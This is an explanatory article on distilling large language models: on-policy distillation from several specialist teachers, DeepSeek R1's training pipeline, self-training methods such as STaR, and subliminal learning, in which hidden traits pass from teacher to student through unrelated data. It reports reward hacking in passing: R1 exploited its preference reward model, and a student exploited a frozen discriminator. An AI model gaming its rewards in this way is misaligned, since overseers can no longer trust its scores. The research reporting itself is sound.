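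Alibaba also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. When the student had 64 tries at each AIME problem, reinforcement learning left its score unchanged, while on-policy distillation raised it from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent for 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 per cent for 2025. With 30 problems a year, each gain is only one more problem solved, which is weak evidence for the claim.

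Thinking Machines Lab tried to make the missing comparison. It fine-tuned an 8B Qwen base model on 400,000 of the examples that Guha and colleagues had published, which brought it to 60 per cent on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent in about 150 training steps. The company extrapolated from the fine-tuning run to estimate that further off-policy training would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. By that estimate, on-policy distillation would take about a ninth of the computation if the teacher's traces already existed, and a thirtieth if someone had to generate them. These savings depend on the trend continuing, since nobody ran the longer training.

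A second experiment had no such gap. The company trained an 8B base model with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Its attempts were also shorter and its batches smaller, so it needed 50 to 100 times less computation overall. Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, and that a student learning from the result can skip the search. Skipping it ought to help a developer catch up with a rival too, provided the developer can get the rival model's scores.

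On-policy distillation is also limited, because the teacher can only score what the student writes and so can't reinforce a method the student never tries. Off-policy training enables the student to try new methods, and on-policy training then makes it use them more reliably. This is why both Alibaba and Thinking Machines Lab did the off-policy phase first.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied reverse KL to Qwen3 students along correct traces that the students had not written, which helps separate the effect of reverse KL from that of practising on one's own text. A 0.6B student gained 4.3 points on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and a 1.7B student gained 2.6, but a 4B student gained nothing and an 8B student lost a point. The large gains of Alibaba's 8B student therefore probably came mostly from practising on its own attempts. This evidence is indirect,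 though, because the traces were for school word problems, which may have had little left to teach an 8B model.

### Several teachers for one student

By 2026 many developers were using on-policy distillation on their largest models, both to shrink models and to combine skills. When developers train one model with reinforcement learning in several fields, gains in one field tend to undo gains in another. To avoid this, they copy a fine-tuned model and train each copy with reinforcement learning in its own field, such as mathematics, programming or web search. These specialists then teach the original model, the student, and the specialist in the relevant field scores each of the student's attempts.

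Xiaomi described this design in January in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), for a model with 309 billion parameters. DeepSeek went further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation entirely replaced the stage of the company's earlier recipe that mixed different kinds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still uses reinforcement learning, but now to train the teachers. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters.

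The same approach appears in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), *Micius-Flash* (2026), the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), whose model learned from five experts. Fu, Huang and colleagues also list Z.ai's GLM-5 among the models trained with this or a closely related method. The designs differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use.

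| Report | Teachers | Teacher probabilities used at each position |
|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | several | the token the student wrote |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | more than ten | all |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | twelve | all |
| *Motif 3* | seven | the token the student wrote |
| *Micius-Flash* | four | the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens, with forward KL |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | two | all |

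DeepSeek uses all the probabilities because it considers scores based on single tokens too noisy, and says they often make training unstable.

A teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses one for areas that no specialist covers, so that the student doesn't forget what it knew. Thinking Machines Lab tested this on a small scale with an 8B Qwen chatbot. Fine-tuning the chatbot on a mixture of company documents and chat lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79 per cent. Distillation from the original chatbot raised the score to 83 per cent, and the model kept its knowledge of the documents.

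After distillation, MiMo-V2-Flash scored higher than its best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, although on three of those eight the best teacher was the student's earlier version. On AIME 2025 it scored 94.1 per cent, against the teacher's 93.9. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it rose from 67.8 to 73.4 per cent, just short of the best teacher's 74.2. The clearest failure was on BrowseComp, a test of web research, where the student rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, against the teacher's 51.7. That teacher came from supervised fine-tuning, while the others that had outscored the student came from reinforcement learning, so its outputs may have been less like the student's.

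Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared ways of combining specialists in mathematics, software engineering and instruction following, starting each time from the same fine-tuned 30B Qwen model. On a scale where 0 is the starting student and 1 is the level of the specialists, on-policy distillation scored 0.94, a single reinforcement learning run on all three fields scored 0.88, and off-policy fine-tuning on the specialists' outputs scored 0.82. The off-policy student was better than the on-policy student at following instructions and only slightly worse at mathematics. Most of the gap between them came from software engineering, where the off-policy student closed 65 per cent of the distance to the specialist, compared with 95 per cent for the on-policy student. Software attempts could run to 50 rounds of actions, and compounding error should do the most damage in long attempts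 like these.

Several of the researchers work at Xiaomi, which uses the method. Other work is less favourable to it. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned off-policy distillation matched the method, and merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* points to similar evidence for specialists that have stayed close to the student. The case for on-policy training is strongest when the student's attempts are long.

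### Why it helps to own the teacher

To grade an attempt, a developer needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. Anyone can compute these probabilities with an open-weight teacher, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Qwen, but a closed model's API doesn't provide them.

The two models usually also need the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If the student writes "subtract" as one token and the teacher's tokenizer divides it into "sub" and "tract", the teacher has no single probability to compare with the student's. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem, but the method still needs the teacher's probabilities.

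The more thorough versions need the weights too. DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a 5,000-token attempt involves about 640 million teacher probabilities. DeepSeek avoids storing them by keeping the teacher's last internal activations and recalculating the probabilities during training. A company can do this with its own models or ones it has downloaded.

A lab's own specialists also have the advantage of resembling the student. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3's 235B model, which was much better at mathematics. The student's AIME 2025 score had risen from 45.4 to 51.5 with the specialist, but with the stronger teacher it ended at 45.6, and its AIME 2026 score fell below where it had started. In a version that compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the AIME 2025 score dropped to 0.9. At the start, the reverse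 KL per token was about 0.19 with the stronger teacher and 0.04 with the specialist. The stronger teacher assigned low probability to much of the student's text, so the student received mostly penalties.

The teacher doesn't necessarily have to be related to the student. Alibaba's small models learned well from the same 235B model and from a 32B one, after first training on their teachers' answers. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* concludes that the two models need compatible thinking patterns and that the teacher must offer something the student hasn't already learned. An outside developer with an open-weight teacher can probably meet the first condition with a round of off-policy distillation. With a closed teacher, the developer can do that round but not the on-policy distillation that would follow.

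### Grading without probabilities

Outsiders can still use a closed model as a teacher to grade their student's answers. The teacher scores each answer out of ten or against a rubric (a list of things a good answer should contain), and reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards. The student learns on-policy, but gets one or a few scores per attempt instead of one per token.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. One model compares several of the teacher's answers with the student's attempts and writes a rubric covering the strengths of the teacher's answers that the student's attempts lack. Another model then grades each attempt by that rubric. The rubrics change as the student improves.

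For open-ended questions, rubric grades can be more useful than the teacher's probabilities. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compared on-policy distillation, off-policy fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and gave the teacher the rubric. On-policy distillation scored 0.618 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, against 0.555 for off-policy fine-tuning, but it levelled off well below the teacher. Reinforcement learning, which optimizes the rubric grades directly, beat it on all three benchmarks.

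Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects, accuses DeepSeek of conducting more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, including some in which Claude graded answers against a rubric and so worked as a reward model. Lambert thinks this was a small experiment. He considers it extremely unlikely that Claude was grading a live training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. He also points out that generating attempts uses most of the computation in reinforcement learning, and that the student has to generate them itself. A lab that buys grades from an API therefore still needs chips to generate the attempts.

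A developer can also train a grader of its own from the teacher's answers. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a paper from Microsoft Research, start with a copy of the student and train it as a discriminator, a model that gives higher scores to the teacher's answers than to the student's. If D is the score, the discriminator's loss is

loss = −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

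where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to raise its own score. The two keep training together, so that as the student's answers become more like the teacher's, the discriminator has to find subtler differences. When the researchers froze the discriminator instead, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

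Ye and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts and trained Qwen and Llama students of 3B to 14B parameters. GPT-4o scored the results on new prompts from the same collection of chats and on other sets, including Dolly. These are the scores for the 14B Qwen student:

| Training | Same collection | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| Imitating GPT-5-Chat's answers | 50.6 | 48.2 |
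| Discriminator | 52.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat itself | 51.7 | 49.8 |

Training with the discriminator beat plain imitation for all five students on every set, and human judges generally preferred the resulting answers too. The paper's claim that the 14B student became comparable to GPT-5-Chat needs more caution, because that student was within 2 points of its teacher before any distillation, so the test barely separates the two models. The experiment shows that outsiders can get more from a closed model's text than imitation gives them, but the training answers were ordinary chat replies of at most 1,536 tokens, so it didn't test the long reasoning for which on-policy training matters most.

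## How a lab passes a reasoning model's behaviour to its successor

After finishing a reasoning model, a lab often goes back to a base model, which has had no reasoning training, and teaches it what the finished model can do. The lab could also keep training the finished model.

Old weights are hard to reuse when the base model changes. DeepSeek's V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, while the larger V4 has 1.6 trillion, arranged differently, so DeepSeek could not simply continue training V3.2's weights. But text written by the old model can be used to train a model of any size or design. A new base model may also know far more. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the larger V4 base model correctly answers 55.2 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 28.3 per cent for V3.2's base. More reinforcement learning on the old model would probably have taught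 it few of those facts, because it would have been learning from its own attempts.

Even when the base model stays the same, a lab has reason to start again from it, because reinforcement learning can leave a model with bad habits that its rewards never penalised, and further training begins with those habits in place. The lab can filter and rewrite the old model's text before the new model learns from it, which it can't do with weights.

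### From R1-Zero to R1

The best-documented case is R1. *DeepSeek-R1* describes every stage, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

DeepSeek began with its base model V3-Base and ran reinforcement learning on it with no fine-tuning first. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and software rewarded correct answers in the right format. The method, group relative policy optimization, scores each attempt against the others at the same question:

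score = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

After 10,400 steps, the model, R1-Zero, had improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024. Its attempts had grown much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" had become five to seven times as common. But R1-Zero was a poor product, because its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and after each trace it gave only the final answer. It was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered.

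DeepSeek used R1-Zero to write training data. It collected thousands of problems, sampled several traces for each, and kept the readable ones with correct answers. People rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model followed those examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek had the traces rewritten mainly to please users. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, and DeepSeek wanted traces that used "I".

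DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base, not R1-Zero, on this small starting set and called the result Dev1. It then put Dev1 through a round of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, to produce Dev2.

DeepSeek then used Dev2 to generate the main dataset. It sampled several attempts at each problem, kept the correct ones, and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, some of them reused from the training data of its chatbot V3. Then it went back to V3-Base again and fine-tuned it on all 800,000 examples, which it also used to train R1's small students. This produced Dev3, which became R1 after a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning.

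In the table, CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval compares two models' responses to open-ended requests.

| Model | Last stage of training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
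| Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on the starting set | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Dev3 was not itself trained with reinforcement learning, yet it beat Dev2 on all five of these tests. Imitating filtered text was enough to pass on what Dev2 had learned by trial and error, although Dev3 did worse on some tests of factual knowledge. Making the fine-tuning data took only 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero and 41,000 for training R1.

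However, R1 scores 9 points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and 4 points lower on GPQA Diamond. The drop came with Dev1, and later training only partly reversed it. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weakness to the small size of the starting set. In a separate experiment on a 7B model, it also found that rewarding the use of a single language slightly lowered programming scores. Token limits may also have contributed, since R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per attempt late in its training, while the limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning was 32,768. Making the traces readable may therefore have reduced R1's ability, but these figures can't show by how much.

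### From one teacher to many

V3, the chatbot whose data went into R1, had itself learned from an R1-series model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that this distillation gave V3 some of R1's habits of checking and reflection, while DeepSeek kept control of the style and length of its answers. DeepSeek was therefore using each line of models to train the other before it published R1.

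Later DeepSeek models, including V3.2, learned from specialist models, as did Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, according to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026). Some of the specialists that DeepSeek merged into V4 by on-policy distillation differ in how long they reason as well as in subject. DeepSeek trained them with different length penalties, so one V4 model can offer a quick mode and two slower ones.

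### Reasoning models as writers of training data

DeepSeek uses R1 to write training data and also sells access to it. The essayist Gwern Branwen thought writing data might be the larger use of OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted that January, Branwen argued that such a model is valuable largely because its output can train the next one, whether or not customers ever use it. According to Branwen, every problem that o1 solved became a training example for its successor, o3.

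A reasoning model can do better by using more computation on a question, for instance by making many attempts, but the gains soon level off. If a lab trains a new model on the best attempts, the new model may produce work of that quality straight away, and the lab can then use the extra computation on harder problems. Branwen further concluded that a lab might keep its strongest models private, use them as teachers, and sell only cheaper student models.

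The idea is older than o1. In expert iteration, a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate a slower "expert", and the improved apprentice then replaces the expert. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, worked similarly. It searched many moves ahead, and its network learned to pick the moves that the search had selected.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the idea to language models' reasoning. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ten worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for thousands of questions. They fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, used the improved model to write a new set, and repeated the process until performance stopped improving. They started each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J, not the latest version, to avoid overfitting. The final model scored 72.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA,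 a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. That was 12.5 points more than GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone, and almost matched the 73.0 per cent scored by a model 30 times its size.

They also showed that this is close to reinforcement learning. To raise the model's average chance of a correct answer, its weights should move in the direction

average over attempts of (1 if correct, 0 if not) × gradient of log p(attempt)

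The gradient is the change in weights that makes an attempt more likely. Wrong attempts contribute zero, so the update is ordinary fine-tuning on the correct ones.

Paul Christiano designed iterated amplification, which he and his colleagues at OpenAI described in 2018, to train models on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. A person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to several copies of a model, and the group does better than one copy would. A new model learns to give the group's answer by itself, and the person then repeats the process with copies of the new model. Unlike STaR, the method doesn't need an answer key, but it assumes that people can split hard questions into parts they can handle.

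### How a student can surpass its teacher

A student model can outperform its teacher because the lab selects which of the teacher's attempts the student learns from. Suppose a teacher solves a problem 40 per cent of the time. The chance that eight independent attempts all fail is 0.6^8, or 1.7 per cent, so at least one is correct about 98 per cent of the time. A lab that can recognise the correct attempts can build a training set that contains only those.

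Training on that set moves the student towards 98 per cent, but may not get it there. No one picks out the student's good attempts on new problems, so it can improve only by having learned which of the teacher's approaches tend to work.

R1-Zero solved 77.9 per cent of AIME problems on a single try and 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 16 tries, which shows that a student could gain from the difference. The evidence that students do so is weaker. Dev3 beat Dev2 on AIME by little more than one problem in 30, and Dev3 was also trained on examples from V3. STaR provides cleaner evidence because GPT-J was its only teacher, although Zelikman and colleagues supplied the ten examples and the answer key.

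A student can also get ahead by starting from a better base model or by learning from several specialists with different strengths.

It is less clear how long the loop can continue. The last round of reinforcement learning added only 1.7 points to R1's AIME score, and DeepSeek says that earlier rounds had already produced most of the gains in mathematics and programming. A lab can look for harder problems or train a larger base model, but repeating the procedure with the same problems and base model has diminishing returns. Branwen also expected the approach to level off, and doubted that skill at mathematics and programming would carry over to much else.

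### Where selection fails

The figure of 98 per cent assumes that every problem is equally hard for the teacher and that each attempt is a fresh chance. Real attempts come from the same weights and tend to repeat the same mistakes. A teacher can average 40 per cent in very different ways:

| How the teacher averages 40 per cent | Problems with a correct attempt in eight |
|---|---|
| It solves every problem 40 per cent of the time | 98% |
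| It solves half the problems 75 per cent of the time and half 5 per cent of the time | 67% |
| It always solves 40 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest | 40% |

In the last case, selection doesn't help. Zelikman and colleagues found that their model got no training signal from questions it always failed. They therefore showed it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint from the training example. This lets the model train on harder questions, but it can also lead the model to invent a justification.

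In the middle case, if the lab keeps every correct attempt, 94 per cent of them will come from the easier half of the problems. Small samples also tend to miss the teacher's rare approaches, so the student's work could become less varied with each round. Going back to the base model may limit this, because each student then starts with the full variety of its pretraining. DeepSeek removed batches of automatically generated web text from V4's pretraining data to reduce the related risk of model collapse, in which models get worse by learning from other models' output.

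The quality of the selected attempts also depends on the checker. Suppose a checker passes every correct attempt but also 10 per cent of wrong ones. If the teacher is right 40 per cent of the time, 87 per cent of the attempts that pass are correct, but that share falls to 34 per cent if the teacher is right only 5 per cent of the time. An imperfect checker therefore lets through the largest share of wrong attempts on the hardest problems, where the student has the most to gain.

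When a student starts level with its teacher, the selection of answers is the main source of new information. Guha and colleagues found that discarding wrong answers made no significant difference, but their student was much weaker than its teacher and could learn a great deal from the teacher's unfiltered answers.

Many tasks have no good way to check an answer. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because it is hard to judge whether they are correct, though a computer can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. To reward helpfulness, DeepSeek used a model trained to predict preferences, but R1 learned to exploit that model. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. For V4, the model being trained grades attempts against rubrics, and DeepSeek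 trains its grading by reinforcement learning too. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but a model that grades its own work may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. DeepSeek's science questions for R1 were multiple-choice, some with only four options. With four options, at least one of eight random guesses will be right 90 per cent of the time, and a checker that tests only the final choice will accept whatever reasoning led to it. Zelikman and colleagues list this as a limitation of STaR, which trains a model on poor reasoning where guessing often succeeds.

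### What labs say about their internal teachers

Dev2 fits Branwen's description well, because DeepSeek never released it and used it to generate R1's reasoning data. There is less evidence about the American companies.

Toner told the Senate that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, citing an interview with Jeff Dean, the company's chief AI scientist, on the podcast Latent Space. Melvin Johnson, who works on Gemini's later training, has described a cycle in which Google releases a larger Pro model, uses it to improve Flash, and then has to push Pro further ahead again.

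Google may also have teachers that the public never sees, but this can only be inferred. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reported in September that Google had repeatedly delayed its new Pro model while releasing four Flash models. An unreleased Pro model could have taught them, but an older one could have too, or Google could have improved Flash in other ways.

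Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects, says that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, but doesn't say which. In the same article, Lambert says that Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. He thinks this was Sonnet 3.5, but gives no source. Branwen made a similar claim in January 2025, but that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on DeepSeek that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei was in a position to know, so the claim is probably wrong about that model, though his denial doesn't cover later ones. Lambert also says that frontier labs keep some models for internal use only, to generate synthetic data. He doesn't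 name a lab, but this is plausible, since DeepSeek did it.

When a lab releases its teacher model, other developers can use it to train their own models. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 399*, described a startup that was using R1 within weeks of its release to build a dataset of about 1.4 million problems, more than half of them in mathematics. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called this a compounding cycle with an element of recursion, since a Chinese company's model was generating data for other developers' next models.

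## What the student fails to copy, and what it picks up unintended

A completely faithful student would give the same probabilities as its teacher after any text. But training minimizes the average loss over prompts the developer chose, so the loss can be close to its minimum while the two models still behave differently on other prompts.

Three tests can show how faithful a copy is. The easiest compares scores on the benchmarks the developer trained for. A harder one compares behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. The hardest compares dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do without instructions, such as refusing dangerous requests or cheating when it can't win.

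A student can match its teacher's test scores and still behave differently on other requests. Suppose a student trains on a teacher's traces for train timetable problems, and both models then solve 90 of 100 new ones. If a timetable shows a train arriving before it leaves, the teacher points out the misprint, but the student, which trained only on timetables without errors, calculates a journey time anyway. If someone asks for help forging a ticket, the teacher refuses, but the student helps because its training examples contained no refusals.

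This example is invented, but the student trained only on MuSiQue's answers failed similarly. It improved on MuSiQue but got worse on QuALITY.

### Students too small for their teachers

A student model can do worse when it learns from a stronger teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten Qwen and Llama students on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems. They compared long reasoning traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from an ordinary 32B chatbot, and solutions from a 72B chatbot with those from a 3B one. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

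| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3B parameters learned more from short solutions, and larger ones learned more from long traces. The evidence that a bigger teacher can be worse is weaker. The 0.5B student scored 3.5 points higher with the small teacher than with the large one, and a 1B Llama student scored 1.9 points higher, but the differences at 1.5B and 3B were under a point. When the training data had one long trace for every four short solutions, the 3B student scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

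Li and colleagues suspect that small students know too little of the subject to follow a strong teacher. Long traces disadvantaged a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size, which supports this. They also found that fine-tuning most changed the likelihood of words such as "wait", "But" and "Let", so a student may pick up the style of a reasoning model before the ability to reason. Still, DeepSeek's 1.5B student became good at contest mathematics by training on R1's long traces, with about a hundred times as many examples as Li and colleagues used. A small student may therefore do badly with a few thousand long traces and seems to need many more.

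In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues (a different team) measured the mismatch one trace at a time. They took 1,000 correct solutions to school word problems and showed the student the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of each. From each point, the student tried four times to finish the solution. A 0.6B Qwen3 student reached the correct answer in 71.0 per cent of its attempts, a 1.7B student in 85.5 per cent and a 4B student in 91.9 per cent.

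Most of the difference came from solutions that the researchers classed as fragile, meaning the smallest student had trouble continuing them. Given part of a correct solution from this group, the smallest student succeeded 48.0 per cent of the time and the 4B student 84.8 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate how much size helps a student follow a trace, because the 4B student could probably have solved many of the problems unaided, and solutions chosen because one student failed on them will tend to look easier when any student tries them again. The test is still useful, because a developer can run it before paying for any training.

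Students also commonly lose factual knowledge. A trace shows how the teacher used a few facts on one problem, but the teacher knows far more than any set of traces contains. This probably explains why DeepSeek's smallest student was so much weaker at science than at contest mathematics. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) raises the possibility that small reasoning models get stuck when they need information that more thinking can't supply. But small size isn't the only cause, since DeepSeek's Dev3 lost some factual knowledge even though it was as large as its teacher.

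### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn things that nobody meant to teach it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher's trait can pass to a student through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Feng, Springer and colleagues used the same design in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They gave a 7B Qwen chatbot a standing instruction to love cats, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the chatbot, without the instruction, on 25,800 of these lists. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it named the cat in 87 per cent of its answers. A second student, trained on the same lists by a different method, did so in only 3 per cent.

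The 87 per cent came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The 3 per cent came from full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. In its simplest form, teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait in one small step, Δ. Let J be the table that lists how much each of the model's outputs changes when each weight changes, for some input. The trait then shifts the teacher's outputs on that input by about JΔ. If the student trains to match those outputs, using squared error as the loss and a learning rate η, its first step is

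student's step = η × JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between the two models' steps is

Δ · (student's step) = η × |JΔ|²

This is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. Matching the teacher's output on an input therefore never moves the student away from the trait, and usually moves it closer, whatever the input is about.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose that learning the trait raised the teacher's a by 1 and left b unchanged. On one unrelated input, the model's output is 2a + b, so the teacher's output is 2 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.1, a training step to close this gap changes the student's a by +0.4 and its b by +0.2. On a second input, the output is a − b and the gap is 1, so the step changes a by +0.1 and b by −0.1. Together, the two steps change a by +0.5 but b by only +0.1, because the changes to b partly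 cancel. If a student started from different weights than the teacher, its outputs would respond differently to changes in its weights, so matching the teacher's outputs could change it in ways unrelated to the trait.

The theorem covers only a single small step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the effect lasts, using a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

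The student never saw a digit during training, but over 100 runs it recognised an average of 55.3 per cent of digits, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The direction that improved the match with the teacher was almost unrelated to the direction that improved digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction). But the overlap was positive in 78 per cent of steps, and it added up over training. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, though the student matched the spare outputs just as well as before.

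### How far subliminal learning reaches

Researchers spent much of 2026 arguing about whether the effect matters outside such experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it was strongest for add-ons of medium size and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues traced the peak at medium size to the use of one learning rate for every size. When they tuned the rate separately for each size, the effect was strongest for the smallest add-ons. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference for cats strongly once they used 500,000 lists. Full fine-tuning therefore needs more data, but the amount is now realistic, since DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for R1.

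Another finding by Nief and colleagues still stands. A student that had picked up a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as in training. With an empty system prompt the figure was 12.9 per cent, not far above the 8.9 per cent before training. Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing, so their high figures may also depend on that match.

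A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns to apply a similar one to itself. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the numbers the teacher generated passed on almost none of the trait.

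They also found that traits a steering vector couldn't produce, including a love of frogs or rabbits, didn't transfer. Feng and colleagues later got both to transfer strongly in the same Qwen chatbot by using the smallest possible add-on and a higher learning rate. The steering account may be right about the cats, but it doesn't reliably predict which traits can transfer.

A company that copies Claude or GPT starts from a different base model, so outside developers have the most reason to care whether the effect crosses between model families. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found a love of owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues did find a very small effect across families when they trained a Llama student and a Qwen student on a million number lists written by a cat-loving Qwen model. The Llama student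 named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while the Qwen student did so in 57 to 80 per cent.

Ordinary language transmits more of a teacher's traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can transfer between different models when the queries cover a broad range of subjects. In the best-known demonstration, phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday questions, and the researchers remove every answer that seems to reveal it. Students from other model families still pick up the preference.

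The filter may simply have been too weak. Feng and colleagues examined data from a teacher that favoured Catholicism and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. Of the answers it checked, a stronger filter rejected about half of those containing such words, but only 2 per cent of the others. Students trained on the data that passed this filter named Catholicism about half as often, in an experiment with one run per setting. At least part of phantom transfer is therefore ordinary learning from hints that are hard to spot, which doesn't require the student to share the teacher's starting weights.

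### Skills, cheating and bad advice

A favourite animal is a harmless trait that can be installed with one sentence of instructions. Dubiński and colleagues tried traits that are harder to install, always with a teacher and student built from the same Qwen model. They trained one teacher to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to counting or spelling. After training only on the text of these answers, the student improved its counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. The teacher's accuracy was 95.2 per cent.

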